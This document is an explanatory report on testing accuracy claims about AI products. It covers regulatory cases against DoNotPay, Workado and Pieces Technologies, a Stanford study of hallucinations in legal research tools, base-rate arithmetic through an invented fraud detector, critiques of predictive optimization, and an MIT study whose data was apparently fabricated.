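Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require independent testing, but it declined, reasoning that the duty to hold evidence was enough protection. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), an analysis of the proposed order, described a duty to post a summary of the evidence on Workado's website. The final order does not include that duty, so customers may still be unable to check a new claim themselves.

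Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The order also set the wording of an email in which Workado had to tell subscribers that it had stopped making the claims.

### The "robot lawyer"

DoNotPay's best-known claim was that its subscription service was "the world's first robot lawyer". The company also promised "ironclad" letters demanding payment, help with lawsuits in small claims court, and "perfectly valid legal documents". A subscription cost $36 every two months. The company's website quoted the *Los Angeles Times* as finding the robot astonishingly similar to human lawyers. According to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc*, the words came from a high-school student's opinion piece in a section of the newspaper's website for articles by young people.

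The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its legal features worked like a lawyer, and that it had no lawyers who could have judged this. A customer who wanted to sue over an assault gave the chatbot only a short phrase describing the incident. The chatbot invited further questions or concerns, answered whatever the customer wrote with the same irrelevant reply about account settings, and then produced a half-page letter. A lawyer would at least have asked when the assault happened, because the deadline for suing might have passed.

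The FTC's complaint against DoNotPay contains two counts, which show how the agency distinguishes an unsupported claim from a false one. The first, for "false or unsubstantiated" claims, covers the statement that the service operated like a human lawyer. The second, for "false claims", covers statements that can be refuted without a study. DoNotPay had said it could check a business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the customer's email address, which it couldn't do. It had also advertised documents, such as a residential lease, that weren't available at the time.

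DoNotPay could have tested the comparison with a lawyer fairly easily by giving the same disputes to its software and to several lawyers, then having other lawyers grade the letters without knowing who wrote them. Someone who can't afford a lawyer might reasonably settle for less, and for that customer the software should be compared with a free template. DoNotPay needed evidence for that comparison too, because it had warned people against "iffy demand letter templates".

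The FTC approved the final order by 5 votes to 0 in January 2025. DoNotPay had to pay $193,000, notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and stop comparing its service to a lawyer unless it had adequate evidence. It neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The company said the complaint concerned "a few hundred customers some years ago" and services it had long since discontinued (ABA Journal, *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*). Two FTC commissioners said the case should not discourage products that reduce the need for expensive lawyers.

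### Legal research tools sold as free of hallucinations

Claims about AI have misled lawyers. After courts reprimanded several for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up, the large legal publishers began selling research tools that were supposed to prevent such hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" from its Lexis+ AI. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, said it avoided hallucinations.

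Both companies used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The software searches a legal database for relevant documents. It then passes them to a language model along with the question, so that the model can base its answer on the documents instead of on its training data. The answer can be wrong if the search finds an irrelevant case, a rule from another state, or a decision that a later court overruled.

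*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) reports a test of three such tools and GPT-4 at Stanford University. The researchers wrote more than 200 legal questions and registered them before the test, so they could not later drop questions that gave inconvenient results. They checked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement, and as incomplete if it was a refusal or lacked proper support from a source.

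The accuracy figure for Ask Practical Law AI comes from Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*. The last column gives the hallucination rate recalculated without incomplete answers.

| Tool | Accurate | Hallucinated | Incomplete | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 17% | 18% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 33% | 25% | 44% |
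| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | about 17% | over 60% | about 47% |

All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, so RAG did help. But their ranking depends on the denominator. Ask Practical Law AI's hallucination rate is about the same as Lexis+ AI's as a share of all questions, but the highest of the three as a share of complete answers.

A real citation can also mislead. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it named a real case with a correct citation, but another judge had written the opinion. LexisNexis's promise covered only "linked legal citations", so it could be literally true of that answer, but few lawyers would read it so narrowly. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* notes that the companies had not precisely defined "hallucination" or provided hard evidence for their claims.

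Thomson Reuters had a good objection to the first version of the study, published in May 2024. That version tested Ask Practical Law AI, which searches how-to guides and checklists, on questions about case law and statutes. The company said the product was not meant for such questions and that Westlaw's tool was the right one for them. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) adds that the researchers had quoted an executive's claim about the Westlaw tool as if it applied to the product they tested.

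The researchers replied that Thomson Reuters had refused their repeated requests for access to the Westlaw tool. The company then granted access, and LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reports that the tool hallucinated nearly twice as often as Lexis+ AI. Thomson Reuters responded that it had tested the tool on hundreds of real research questions, with two lawyers grading the answers. Such testing is the right kind of evidence for an accuracy claim, but customers need the questions and grading rules to judge it.

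The researchers designed their questions to expose weaknesses, so the 33% doesn't measure the error rate in a lawyer's ordinary work. With about 200 questions, chance could also move the figure by six or seven percentage points either way. Even so, a single counterexample refutes a promise of 100%. The results are now old. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that LexisNexis released a newer tool, Protégé, in January 2025, and Westlaw's CoCounsel followed in August. The test doesn't show how often either hallucinates.

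### An error rate for hospital summaries

Definitions mattered even more for Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. In August 2023, Pieces Technologies (2023) announced that it had produced a million summaries with a hallucination rate of "<.001". Further down, the press release gave the rate of "severe" hallucinations as less than 0.1%. The two figures agree if the first is a fraction, because 0.001 equals 0.1%, or one in 1,000.

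Dallas Innovates' *Irving’s Pieces Technologies Launches ‘Sculpted AI’ for Health Systems* later reported the company's severe hallucination rate as "under 0.001%", or one in 100,000, which is a hundred times lower than the original figure of 0.001. The software may have improved that much, or someone may have added a percent sign to the original fraction by mistake.

A rate this low is very hard to verify. By the calculation used for Utah's acne prescriptions, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe error to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 100,000. They would also have to compare each summary with the patient's record, since an invented detail may look plausible on its own.

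The rate also depends on what counts as an error and what the company divides by. Imagine that reviewers check 10,000 summaries of 20 sentences each. They find 300 sentences with invented details, spread over 280 summaries. In 40 summaries an invented detail could affect treatment, and in two of those, one sentence could lead to a death. The same audit supports all of these figures:

| What the company reports | Calculation | Rate |
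|---|---|---|
| Summaries with any invented detail | 280 / 10,000 | 2.8% |
| Summaries with a detail that could affect treatment | 40 / 10,000 | 0.4% |
| Sentences with any invented detail | 300 / 200,000 | 0.15% |
| Summaries with a potentially fatal detail | 2 / 10,000 | 0.02% |
| Sentences with a potentially fatal detail | 2 / 200,000 | 0.001% |

Real studies show the same problem on a smaller scale. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* tested five language models on questions about orthodontics. The overall hallucination rate was seven times the rate of hallucinations with clinical consequences. The models differed by up to 27 percentage points in their overall rates but by only up to 6 in their rates of hallucinations with clinical consequences, and those smaller differences could have been due to chance.

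Reviewers also have to decide whether a reasonable inference is a hallucination. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer*, a model inferred a brain complication of liver disease from a patient's confusion and history of cirrhosis. Raters labelled such inferences hallucinations because nobody had stated them in the call, but did not report them as inaccurate. More worryingly, several summaries recorded a drug as given when the doctor had only considered it or had it ready. Raters mentioned missing details more often than misreported ones, but a hallucination rate does not count omissions.

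The Texas Attorney General investigated Pieces and announced a settlement in September 2024. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, his office found that the advertised rates were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals. At least four major Texas hospitals were using the software. Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles With Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024) notes that state law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, but Pieces paid nothing. The company agreed to explain its performance figures more clearly and to tell customers how its products could cause harm.

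Pieces denied wrongdoing and said the Attorney General's press release misrepresented the agreement. The company told HIPAA Journal that it had accurately stated its hallucination rate. The settlement doesn't establish that the rate was false, because the Attorney General called it only "likely inaccurate". Requiring Pieces to explain its figures was still sensible, because a hospital can't interpret a rate of 0.001% without knowing what the company counted.

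### Why a settlement is not a finding of fraud

Workado, DoNotPay and Pieces all settled without admitting wrongdoing, and no court tested the allegations. The FTC can issue a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that a company broke the law, which is a much lower standard than proof at trial. A company may also settle an accusation it considers unfair because fighting it would cost more. Some of the evidence against Workado doesn't depend on its settlement, because the Norwegian students had published their test results and anyone could compare them with the company's advertisements.

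DoNotPay did not admit the FTC's allegations, but if it fails to pay the $193,000, the order lets the FTC treat the facts in the complaint as true when it sues for the money, including in a bankruptcy case. The order doesn't establish those facts for any other purpose.

The FTC did not allege that either Workado or DoNotPay set out to deceive. The evidence that comes closest to suggesting intent is from DoNotPay's dealings with the State Bar of California, which regulates lawyers in the state. In January 2022 the chief executive promised the Bar that the company would stop using the phrase "world's first robot lawyer", but the company kept using it. In June 2023 the company told the Bar that it had removed the phrase from its website and social media, but the FTC alleged that the phrase still appeared there afterwards. DoNotPay therefore knew that a regulator objected to the phrase, but this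 does not show that it knew the service was unlike a lawyer.

The claim about checking websites from an email address comes closer to fraud, because whoever built that feature presumably knew what it did. A prosecutor would still have to show that the people responsible for the advertisement knew too. In the Texas case, fraud would depend on whether Pieces knew that its advertised hallucination rate was wrong. Goodwin's *Texas AG Reaches First-of-Its-Kind Settlement With Healthcare AI Company* (2024) summarises the allegations as misrepresenting that rate and overstating the software's accuracy and safety, and a company can do both by mistake. The Attorney General's finding that the figures "may have deceived" hospitals is about their effect on customers, not what Pieces knew.

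## What the cases share and how to check a new claim

Advertising law requires sellers to have evidence for their claims, but anyone deciding whether to rely on a tool also needs to know how good that evidence is. The table compares the seven uses.

| Use | Claim | Construct | Ground truth | Strongest test | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging honesty and character | Software can tell from words or a face whether to trust someone | Honesty, character | Verified lies in 12% of reports | Pooled results for 3,653 text classifiers: 74% accurate when half the statements are lies | Weak ground truth, and irrelevant differences between photographs |
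| Decoding thoughts | Software can turn brain activity into words | What a person hears, sees or imagines | The known story, film or sentence | The Texas decoder's output became unintelligible with another person's scans | Some EEG systems scored as well on noise |
| Replacing survey respondents | Simulated people answer as real ones would | Public opinion | Surveys and election results | Forecasts of 14 Senate races: typical error of 8.3 points, against 6.4 for polls | No new information about opinion |
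| Forecasting | AI predicts events as well as the best people | The chance of an event | What happened | Live contest in summer 2026: a near tie with professionals | None in the live contests, but possible leakage in tests on past events |
| Diagnosis | AI diagnoses better than doctors and improves care | The patient's illness and recovery | Final diagnoses and later health | Kenyan trial with 9,691 patients: no established benefit | Doctors in Microsoft's test could not look anything up |
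| Reading laws and contracts | A model can report a word's ordinary meaning | What ordinary readers understand | Surveys of readers | 138 insurance scenarios: GPT-4 predicted the majority's verdict 83% of the time | Answers change with the wording |
| Advertised accuracy | "98.3%" accurate, or free of hallucinations | Who wrote a text, or whether an answer is right | Known authorship and cited sources | Stanford's test of legal tools: 17% to 33% of answers hallucinated | Tests on the wrong material, and undefined errors |

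Forecasting has the cleanest record, largely because events soon show publicly whether a forecast was right. Elsewhere, six faults recur. Some tools measure the wrong thing, such as recruiters' impressions instead of character. Others have weak ground truth, or look good only because of an unfair comparison. Leakage has given away answers in tests that seemed rigorous. Many tools have never been tested in use, so nobody knows whether they improve decisions. Finally, some clients unknowingly receive a substitute, such as generated answers when they paid for interviews. An accuracy test may not detect this, because the substitute can happen to be accurate.

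### Ten steps, cheapest first

A buyer, journalist, judge or reviewer can look for these faults in the following order:

1. Write the claim as a sentence that a test could show to be wrong. It should name the tool's version, the people, the setting and the outcome.
2. Ask the seller what result would count against the claim, and get the answer in writing before anyone runs a test. If no result would, there is nothing to check.
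3. Find out who produced the evidence and who paid. A financial interest doesn't refute a result, but it is a reason to want the raw data or a repetition by someone else.
4. Get the definition of an error and the denominator of every percentage.
5. Check the dates and the origin of the data. The questions should be newer than the model's training text, and whoever supposedly collected the data should be able to confirm it.
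6. Recalculate the results at the real base rate.
7. Run the tool on noise or shuffled inputs. The control should remove the information that the tool claims to use and leave everything else in place.
8. Repeat the test with the question reworded, and several times with the same wording.
9. Compare the tool with current practice, on the same kind of cases and against the same outcome.
10. Run a pilot with a written rule for stopping it.

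The first six steps need only documents, a calculator and persistence. A judge or journalist can rarely carry out the remaining steps but can ask whether the seller has. If the seller refuses to answer, nobody outside the company has a reason to rely on the tool, though it may still work.

### An invented fraud detector

Suppose a company offers a benefits agency a language model that reads claim files and ranks them by likelihood of fraud. The company advertises "94% accuracy". The agency receives 100,000 claims a year and can investigate 2,000. These figures are invented.

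The brochure's claim is too vague to test, so the agency rewrites it as a prediction that, among next year's claims, the 2,000 the tool ranks highest will include more fraudulent ones than the 2,000 staff would have picked with their current checklist. The seller agrees that an equal or lower number would refute the prediction.

The evidence comes from the seller's own test on 2,000 old files from another agency, half of them labelled fraudulent and half honest. The tool flagged 94% of the fraudulent claims and cleared 94% of the honest ones. But a claim was labelled fraudulent if officials had stopped the payment, even if the claimant later won an appeal, and honest if nobody had investigated it. The files labelled fraudulent also contained notes that officials wrote after an investigation began, which a new claim wouldn't have, so the tool may have learned to recognise signs of an investigation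 rather than fraud.

To estimate the base rate, the agency investigates 500 randomly chosen claims and finds 10 frauds, or 2%. With a sample this small, the true rate could be from about 1% to 4%.

Next, the agency's analysts shuffle the claimants' statements among the seller's test files, leaving the officials' notes in place. Accuracy falls only from 94% to 91%, so the tool was hardly using what claimants wrote. When the analysts restore the statements and delete everything added after the day of the claim, the tool correctly classifies 70% of the fraudulent claims and 70% of the honest ones. The table applies both results to a year's claims, of which 2% are fraudulent.

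| Accuracy on fraudulent / honest claims | Fraudulent claims flagged | Honest claims flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% / 94% (advertised) | 1,880 | 5,880 | 24% |
| 70% / 70% (later notes deleted) | 1,400 | 29,400 | 4.5% |

Despite the poor result in the second row, a pilot is worth running once the ranking is stable, because the agency would investigate only the 2,000 highest-ranked claims, where fraud should be more common than among all the flagged ones. With a reworded prompt, only 1,300 of the top 2,000 claims stay there, so whether 700 people face an investigation depends on the phrasing. Averaging the ranks from ten wordings raises the number of claims that stay to 1,800.

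For the pilot, the agency randomly divides the year's claims into two halves. Staff investigate the tool's 1,000 top-ranked claims in one half and 1,000 claims chosen with the checklist in the other. Investigators don't know which method picked a claim, and payments continue until they reach a finding. The agency will stop the pilot if the tool has found fewer frauds than the checklist after 500 investigations in each half. If the tool's true success rate is 14% and the checklist's is 10%, the agency would stop the pilot by chance about 2% of the time.

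At the end of the pilot, the agency has found 140 frauds among the 1,000 people at the top of the tool's list and 100 among the 1,000 picked by the checklist. The difference is four percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 6.8), so the agency can now say that the tool finds more fraud than the checklist for the same number of investigations. It can't repeat the figure of 94%, and it has no basis for stopping anyone's payment because of a score, since 860 of the 1,000 people from the tool's list were honest.

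### More accuracy or more staff

In 2,000 investigations a year, the tool would find about 80 more frauds than the checklist. The agency could also find about 80 more by doing 800 extra investigations with the checklist, if the success rate stayed at 10%. The agency should therefore compare the price of the software with the cost of those extra investigations.

Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, analyse this choice for programmes that look for people in need. They define a prediction-access ratio:

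ratio = gain from screening more people / gain from predicting better.

The gains are increases in the share of the neediest people whom the programme finds. Suppose it is looking for the worst-off fifth of a population, can screen one fifth, and has a model that explains 25% of the variation in need (R² = 0.25). Under the simplest assumptions, that need and the model's errors both follow a bell curve, the programme finds 44% of those people. Raising R² to 0.45 increases this to 54%, and screening two fifths of the population instead increases it to 69%. The gain from extra screening is about 2.4 times the gain from the better model, so the extra screening is the better buy unless it costs more than 2.4 times as much.

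Better prediction has a larger effect than screening more people mainly when a model explains almost none or almost all of the variation in outcomes. Records of hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers showed a similar pattern. But Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues assume that screening someone who doesn't need help does no harm, which is reasonable for an offer of job counselling but wrong for a fraud investigation. The 800 extra investigations would involve about 720 more honest people, whereas the tool would reduce the number of honest people investigated from 1,800 to 1,720.

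### "Against Predictive Optimization"

The agency in this example did most of the testing itself. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue that developers and the institutions that use their tools should bear that burden. They define predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict an individual's future and then making a decision about that individual based on the prediction. The definition covers a college that admits applicants according to their predicted first-year grades, but not one whose software imitates the past choices of admissions officers, because that software doesn't predict a future event.

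Most of the seven uses in the first table fall outside this definition, but software that predicts a job candidate's performance meets it. The fraud detector is a borderline case because it predicts what an investigation will find, but any fraud has already happened.

From 387 reports, articles and web pages, Wang and colleagues collected 47 possible examples and chose eight with serious consequences. These tools inform decisions on bail, child-welfare investigations, hiring, support for students, loans, suicide checks, extra medical care and life insurance. The researchers raise seven objections to them:

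- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A student may be likely to drop out because of a planned move to another city, and tutoring won't change that. The decision can also alter the outcome, as when higher bail makes reoffending more likely.
- The target may not match the construct. Hiring software has represented job performance by one-year retention for flight attendants and by clients' ratings for tutors.
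- The training data may not resemble the place of use. In some jurisdictions that used one American bail tool, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in its training data, so its thresholds led to too many detentions.
- Many social outcomes are hard to predict by any method. COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, draws on 137 pieces of information, yet a simple model with two was nearly as accurate.
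- Performance differs between groups in ways that better engineering can't fully remove.
- People need a way to contest a decision, and providing one uses up much of the promised saving. Dutch authorities wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud after introducing a predictive algorithm in 2013. Many of the decisions rested on incorrect data that the parents could not challenge. The prime minister and cabinet eventually resigned.
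- People adapt to the score, which is known as Goodhart's law. A proposal to give donated kidneys to the patients who would gain the most years of life failed partly because it would have given people with kidney disease a reason to neglect their kidneys.

The objection about groups has a mathematical core. If *b* is the base rate in a group, the share of its honest or harmless members whom a tool wrongly flags is

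false positive rate = sensitivity × [*b* / (1 − *b*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV].

Suppose a tool has a sensitivity of 60% in each of two groups, and half its flags are correct in each. If the base rate is 10% in the first group and 20% in the second, the tool wrongly flags 6.7% of the harmless people in the first and 15% in the second. The developer can equalise these false positive rates only by letting the sensitivity or the share of correct flags differ between the groups. A seller who simply calls the tool "fair" hasn't answered the political question of which inequality is least bad.

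Wang and colleagues conclude that any use of predictive optimization should be presumed illegitimate unless its developer can explain how it avoids these flaws. They deliberately set a low standard for legitimacy, under which a system must at least deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that its makers promise. Their rubric has 27 questions, two to five for each flaw. Campaigners can put these to an agency, and developers can use them to find problems before release. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston, Kawakami and Zhu (2022) had also turned ideas about validity into questions for deciding whether to build a tool at all.

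### Objections to the default

The evidence doesn't fully support condemning the whole category. Wang and colleagues found at least partial support for all 56 combinations of tool and flaw, but they had chosen both the tools and the flaws. Many of the entries, including all seven for the life-insurance tool, rest on circumstantial evidence or their own analysis because, they explain, companies disclose little. Limited disclosure is a good reason not to trust a tool, but it doesn't show that the tool has the flaw. The title of their summary for general readers, *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)*, is also much too broad, since the paper is about predictions for individuals and AI now forecasts public events about as well as the best people do.

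A second objection is that many policy problems need only a prediction, as the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues had argued. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, for example, needs to know whether it will rain, and the umbrella won't affect the weather. Wang and colleagues reply that they came across no real policy problem like this. Choosing which past claims to investigate seems fairly close to one, since an investigation can't change whether a claim was fraudulent, though this reasoning doesn't cover what officials do afterwards.

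In *Predictive AI is Terrible (just not as terrible as humans)*, Inzlicht argues that human judgments are also biased and inconsistent, so what matters is whether a tool improves on them. Inzlicht thinks it usually does. This is a response to Narayanan and Kapoor's book *AI Snake Oil*, but the point applies to the paper too. Solove and Matsumi (2024) call this the "Awful Human Argument" and answer that machines often bring new problems and draw attention away from what was wrong with the decision in the first place. Both arguments are about general tendencies, so assessing a particular tool requires comparing it directly with current practice.

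Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative is worse. They also accept that a travel agency choosing whom to send advertisements needs less justification than a court setting bail. More justification is needed when the consequences are severe, when people can't go elsewhere, and when the decision imposes a burden rather than offering an opportunity. The alternatives they discuss include simple scoring formulas, and lotteries among people who meet a minimum standard.

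The 2023 draft called predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate", while the abstract that Wang and colleagues published in 2024 says more mildly that the problems with predictive optimization "cause it to fail on its own terms". The burden of evidence still lies with developers. All four researchers also co-wrote, with many others, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025). According to a blog post about that paper, *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025), introducing such a tool is a policy change, and institutions should evaluate it against the decisions they would have made without it. This is a better rule than a general presumption because institutions then test the old practice along with the new one, and the developer can still be required to pay for the test.

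### What reporting checklists can't detect

Researchers have drawn up checklists so that readers can find the information they need to answer these questions. REFORMS, which Kapoor, Narayanan and 17 others published in 2024, has 32 questions for any science that uses machine learning, including several about leakage. TRIPOD-LLM covers medical research on language models, including how researchers prompted the model and judged its answers. CONSORT-AI adds 14 items on AI to a long-established checklist for reporting clinical trials, and SPIRIT-AI covers the plan researchers write before a trial of AI begins. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out that both assume the tool stays the same during the trial, which is often untrue of a chatbot.

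A completed checklist shows that the researchers addressed each item, but not that their answers are true. Shared data and code allow a stronger check. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites research that found non-trivial coding errors in about a quarter of articles, even in fields that require sharing. Rerunning the code can expose such errors, but it will also reproduce results based on invented data.

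### The MIT paper on AI and innovation

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a paper on the effects of giving an AI tool to 1,018 scientists at a large, unnamed American company. The tool supposedly suggested recipes for new materials. The paper reported 44% more new materials, 39% more patents and 17% more prototypes, with the best scientists gaining most. Two prominent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised the paper. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* records that the European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service cited it.

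The study described much of what a careful reader would look for: a randomised introduction of the tool, a large sample, several outcomes and small *p*-values. These details don't support its claims if the experiment didn't take place.

The doubts came from outside economics. Dugan and Lahart report in *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* (Wall Street Journal, November 2025) that the computer scientist Charles Elkan wrote to Acemoglu and Autor in January 2025. Elkan thought the technology was too good for its supposed date and wondered why the company wasn't publicising such valuable software. The two economists took the matter to MIT. In May the university asked for the paper to be withdrawn. It states in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it has "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data".

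MIT has not published the outcome of its review, citing student privacy, so the public record doesn't establish exactly what happened. According to Dugan and Lahart, Toner-Rodgers told other students that the data was real and that he had faked an agreement to use it after the company wanted to pull out. Corning and 3M, the two companies that Elkan thought large enough, both deny running the experiment or sharing data with Toner-Rodgers. The reporters write that he appears to have invented the entire study. In the blog post *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, a materials scientist calls the work "entirely fraudulent", but infers this from signs such as an implausible mix of specialists and results that were clean on every measure. Those signs justify asking questions but don't prove fabrication, since real experiments occasionally have tidy results.

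A reader with access to the drafts would have had firmer evidence. The scientists worked in 421 teams in the April 2024 draft and 221 in the September draft. The share of idea generation done by AI also fell, from "more than three-quarters" to 57%.

A dataset can have poor provenance even when nobody intends to deceive. Dominy (2026), in *Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset*, describes a collection of children's photographs that somebody gathered from websites about autism and posted on Kaggle, a site for sharing data. Nobody had verified which children were autistic. More than 90 published papers had used the pictures by December 2025, many to train software meant to detect autism, before a reviewer noticed the problem. Anyone could download the dataset, so openness alone was not a safeguard.

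Checking where data came from means asking the supposed source. Companies often have good reasons to stay anonymous in a published paper, but an editor or university can still confirm with the company in confidence that the data exists and that the company supplied it. The contact details should not come from the researcher. In January 2025 Corning complained to the World Intellectual Property Organization about the web address corningresearch.com. The organization found that Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered it. What he used it for isn't publicly known, but whoever controlled the address could have answered an email sent there asking Corning to confirm the study.
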